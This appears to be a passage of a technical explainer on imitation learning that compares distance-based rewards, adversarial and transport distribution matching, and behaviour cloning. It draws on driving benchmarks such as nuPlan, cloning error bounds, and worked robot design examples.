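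Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network in four ways. They tested it in a simple highway simulator and on nuPlan, a benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of human driving and scored out of 100.

| Training | Highway: crashed or left the road | nuPlan, replayed traffic | nuPlan, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 48.7% | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL (adversarial) | 9.3% | 51.7 | 58.7 |
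| Cloning alternating with reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Distance reward | 7.3% | 90.4 | 86.5 |

On the highway, the distance reward and AIRL gave similar results, but AIRL needed three times as many steps. On nuPlan, the distance reward did far better, and AIRL was unstable even with a gradient penalty and other safeguards. The policy's inputs are the road, the route and the surrounding traffic, but not the recorded path, so it can also drive where no recording exists. When the surrounding traffic reacted, the policy scored higher than an exact replay of the human's drive, which scored 82.0.

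The exact form of the distance reward matters as much as the choice of route. When the researchers used the raw distance δ as the reward, the score in reacting traffic fell to 47.6, below AIRL's. They attribute this to unstable training, but early termination may also have contributed. With their discount factor of 0.7, a constant error of δ metres adds up to a discounted penalty of δ / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3δ, over a long episode. If the raw-distance version kept the crash penalty of 1, an agent that expected to stay more than 0.3 metres off the path would get a higher return by crashing.

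### Where a path can stand in for a distribution

Canevaro and colleagues describe their reward as a "soft surrogate for occupancy matching". As the exponential gets steeper, the position term approaches a reward of 1 for being exactly where the driver was and 0 for being anywhere else. The description is accurate in their simulator because each replayed scene has one recorded drive, so the driver's distribution of behaviour in that scene is a single path. An agent that followed every path exactly would also match the drivers' distribution over all scenes.

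The two objectives favour different behaviour when drivers respond to the same situation in different ways. Suppose drivers pass a parked lorry on the left in 60 per cent of recordings and on the right in 40 per cent, and the agent can't tell which recording it is in. For simplicity, let the distance reward be 1 if the agent passes on the recorded side and 0 otherwise. An agent that always goes left earns 0.6 on average, while one that reproduces the drivers' mixture earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Maximising the distance reward therefore means always going left, while matching the distribution means going right 40 per cent of the time. Always going left is enough for a car that only has to get past the lorry, but a realistic traffic simulator has to reproduce the mixture.

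A badly chosen conversion from distance to reward can even favour driving into the lorry. Suppose the two paths are equally common and 2d apart. With exp(−distance), the agent earns x = exp(−d) in the middle and (1 + x²)/2 on average if it picks a side, so picking a side is always better, by (1 − x)²/2. Canevaro and colleagues make the same argument for their exponential, but they overstate the advantage because they assume that the agent picks the recorded side. With plain negative distance, both choices earn −d on average. With exp(−distance²/σ²), the kind of curve DeepMimic uses, the middle earns more if the paths are close. At d = σ/2, the middle earns 0.78 and picking a side earns 0.68 on average.

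The claim also depends on the other cars not reacting. If the agent brakes early and the car behind it brakes too, the recording no longer shows what the driver would have done. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would not be well defined in a reactive simulator. Clock matching is stricter than occupancy matching even with a single path, because it also fixes the order and timing.

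### Condition by condition

The table covers the conditions that most often decide the choice.

| Condition | Distance reward | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, fixed start | Works well if the signal is strong along the whole path | Can work, but may ignore order |
| Varied starts or goals | Needs a fitting demonstration for each episode | Needs demonstrations that cover the variation |
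| Several good ways to do the task | Tends to settle on one | Aims for the demonstrator's mixture |
| Agent slower or faster than the demonstrator | Needs checkpoints or ordered coverage, not a clock | Tolerates delay but also copies pauses |
| Images only | Needs a good embedding | Needs a good embedding |
| Chance changes what the agent should do | Poor with a clock | Better if the demonstrations include such events |
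| No resets to demonstrated states | Needs a signal that reaches far from the path | Needs some overlap or a smooth discriminator |
| Little practice possible | A fixed reward helps | Transport is usually a safer choice than a discriminator |
| Reward needed elsewhere | Only where the demonstration still applies | Only if the form of the reward is restricted |

When agents learn from images, the quality of the embedding can matter more than the choice between the two routes. In *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained agents whose camera images contained disturbances that the demonstrations lacked, such as noise or a different background. A discriminator could recognise the agent from the background alone, so they trained the embedding to predict which action connects two successive images. This favours features that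 the agent controls. Their reward uses both routes, adding a transport term for the whole trajectory to a discriminator term for single steps.

The agents came within 5 per cent of the demonstrator on four tasks when parts of the images were randomly masked. A changed background was much harder to handle than masking or noise. Removing the discriminator mainly slowed learning, whereas removing the training on actions lowered the final performance. The method assumes that actions have the same effects in both environments, so it doesn't suit a robot that learns from a differently built one.

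**Random events.** A distance reward can handle random events as long as returning to the path is still the right response. When Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the steering and acceleration, their policy still scored above 82 in traffic that reacted to it. Diffusion Planner, a larger model trained on recordings without practice, fell to nearly 40.

Chance is a bigger problem when it changes what the agent should do next. If the corridor agent's first move fails, clock matching with exp(−d) favours turning back before the key, as it did for the agent with the slow motor. A demonstrator who slips would still fetch the key, so a collection that includes such slips contains the right response. The agent can learn that response through distribution matching if the recorded state includes the key. None of the experiments described here compares the two routes under this kind of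 randomness.

Rewards that fade quickly with distance from the demonstration depend on the agent starting near it, as DeepMimic's characters and the simulated cars did. A physical machine can't start in mid-air or mid-traffic, so checkpoints or a measure such as MPG's p are more practical for it because they give a signal further from the demonstration.

The amount of practice differs widely even within a route. The driving policy trained for 100 million simulated steps and used 4.7 times as much computing time as cloning. ROT, which combines transport with cloning, needed only an hour of practice per task on a real robot arm. The adversarial alternative needed more than an hour.

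**Reusing the reward.** A trained policy can work in situations where its reward can't. The driving reward can't score a scene without a recording, but the policy handled starting left turns, which were missing from its training data, about as well as Diffusion Planner did. Training a new agent requires the reward itself, and most learned rewards are unsuitable for that. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that MPG's reward can't train a new policy from scratch because it changes along with the agent. A fixed reward can also fail. They tested DVD, a discriminator trained only on demonstrations and then frozen, and its success rate averaged 14.6 per cent because the agent learned to exploit it. Ziebart and colleagues' road preferences are better suited to reuse because they apply to any destination.

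### When cloning is enough

Neither route is needed if a clone already does the task. Foster and colleagues give conditions under which the clone's errors don't accumulate over long episodes. Their basic result assumes a deterministic demonstrator, a set of candidate policies Π that includes the demonstrator's own, and a total reward between 0 and R per episode. The clone has to use the same parameters at every step and minimise the sum of −log π(a | s). With n demonstrated trajectories, its expected shortfall is then at most a constant times

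R × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the episode, H, doesn't appear. Fitting complete trajectories limits the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an episode, and such a departure costs at most R.

With log|Π| = 10 and 1,000 demonstrations, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.01 for an episode of any length if success is worth 1. If each of 100 steps can earn 1, R is 100 and the bound is 1, which is still a hundredth of the possible total. If the clone instead learns a separate policy for each of the 100 steps, and the logarithm for each step's set of candidates is 10, the bound for a success worth 1 rises to 100 × 10 / 1,000 = 1, which guarantees nothing. Foster and colleagues confirmed the main prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game, where longer episodes did not increase the clone's relative shortfall.

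They also compare cloning with interactive learning, as in DAgger, whose bound is proportional to

μ × H × log|Π| / n

where μ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. When μ is small and every step can earn a reward, this grows with H just as cloning's bound does. Without further assumptions about the set of policies, interactive learning can't improve on cloning in the worst case. For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, cloning's bound can grow with H², although it grows only with H if mistakes are recoverable.

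"Interactive" here means asking the demonstrator for new labels, which is narrower than its meaning in most of the methods above. GAIL practises in the environment but never asks for more labels, so the comparison with DAgger doesn't show how much GAIL's practice adds. Later theoretical results are mixed. Simchowitz and colleagues' examples show that cloning can still fail badly with continuous actions, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result implies that inverse reinforcement learning improves on cloning only if the reward is restricted.

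Driving is far from meeting these assumptions, because human drivers vary, they know things that the recording omits, and steering is continuous. Canevaro and colleagues' clone scored 32.4 in traffic that reacted to the car. Network size was not the main problem, since going from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters raised the score only from 28.9 to 32.1. Adding information about the car's own motion raised the distance-trained policy's score in replayed traffic from 78.8 to 90.4 but lowered a cloned transformer's from 61.3 to 54.8. In recordings, a car that is braking usually continues to brake, so a clone can predict the next action without learning why the driver braked.

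However, this plain clone is a weak example of learning from recordings. Flow Planner, a larger model that predicts trajectories and also learns without practice, scored 83.3 in reacting traffic, about three points below the distance-trained policy. A well-designed clone is therefore worth trying before concluding that the task requires a reward.

A demonstration reward is also unnecessary if a cloned policy succeeds often enough to learn from the task reward. Mu and Su cite AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. If the task reward is sparse and the simulator can restart from any state, Salimans and Chen's restarts are another option. If the demonstrator is available during training, their corrections may be more useful than either kind of reward.

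### Three choices

**A backflip from one motion clip** suits a distance reward with clock matching, exponential terms, starts throughout the clip and early termination. The clip has no actions, the movement has one correct order, gravity largely fixes its timing, and a simulated character can start in any recorded pose. An adversarial motion prior would remove the timing that the flip depends on. ADD is worth trying if the reward weights prove hard to set. The test of success is whether the torso completes a full rotation and the feet land first, because a high reward doesn't rule out the small backward hop described in DeepMimic.

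**Varied household grasps from fifty demonstrations.** If a person controlled the robot remotely, the recordings include actions, so cloning is the first thing to try, with the object's position measured relative to the hand. Fifty demonstrations may cover one kind of mug well, but with ten kinds of object there are only five for each. Clock matching is a poor choice because it requires choosing which of the fifty recordings to follow, and perhaps none of them fits the object in front of the robot.

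If the clone fails and the robot can practise, distribution matching on these relative positions is a better choice, with a task reward for lifting the object. Transport combined with cloning suits a real arm with limited time. If the robot fails mainly with unfamiliar objects, more practice may not be enough, and recordings of related tasks are likely to help more, as they did for MPG. MPG's results come from simulated tasks with exact object positions, so a robot with only a camera may gain less.

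Suppose a robot must learn **an assembly task from one video with pauses**. The video has no action labels, its speed is arbitrary, and the parts have to go together in order. Clock matching and transport would both reward the robot for waiting as long as the person did.

The designer should cut the pauses from the video, end it when the assembly is complete, and reward ordered checkpoints or ordered coverage in a learned embedding. Each checkpoint should mark a visible change, such as a peg entering a hole. A camera may not show whether the peg is fully seated, so that step needs a force sensor or a person's judgement. A separate reward for the finished assembly should be larger than all the checkpoint rewards combined, so the robot can't do better by repeating the easy stages or stopping just before the last one.
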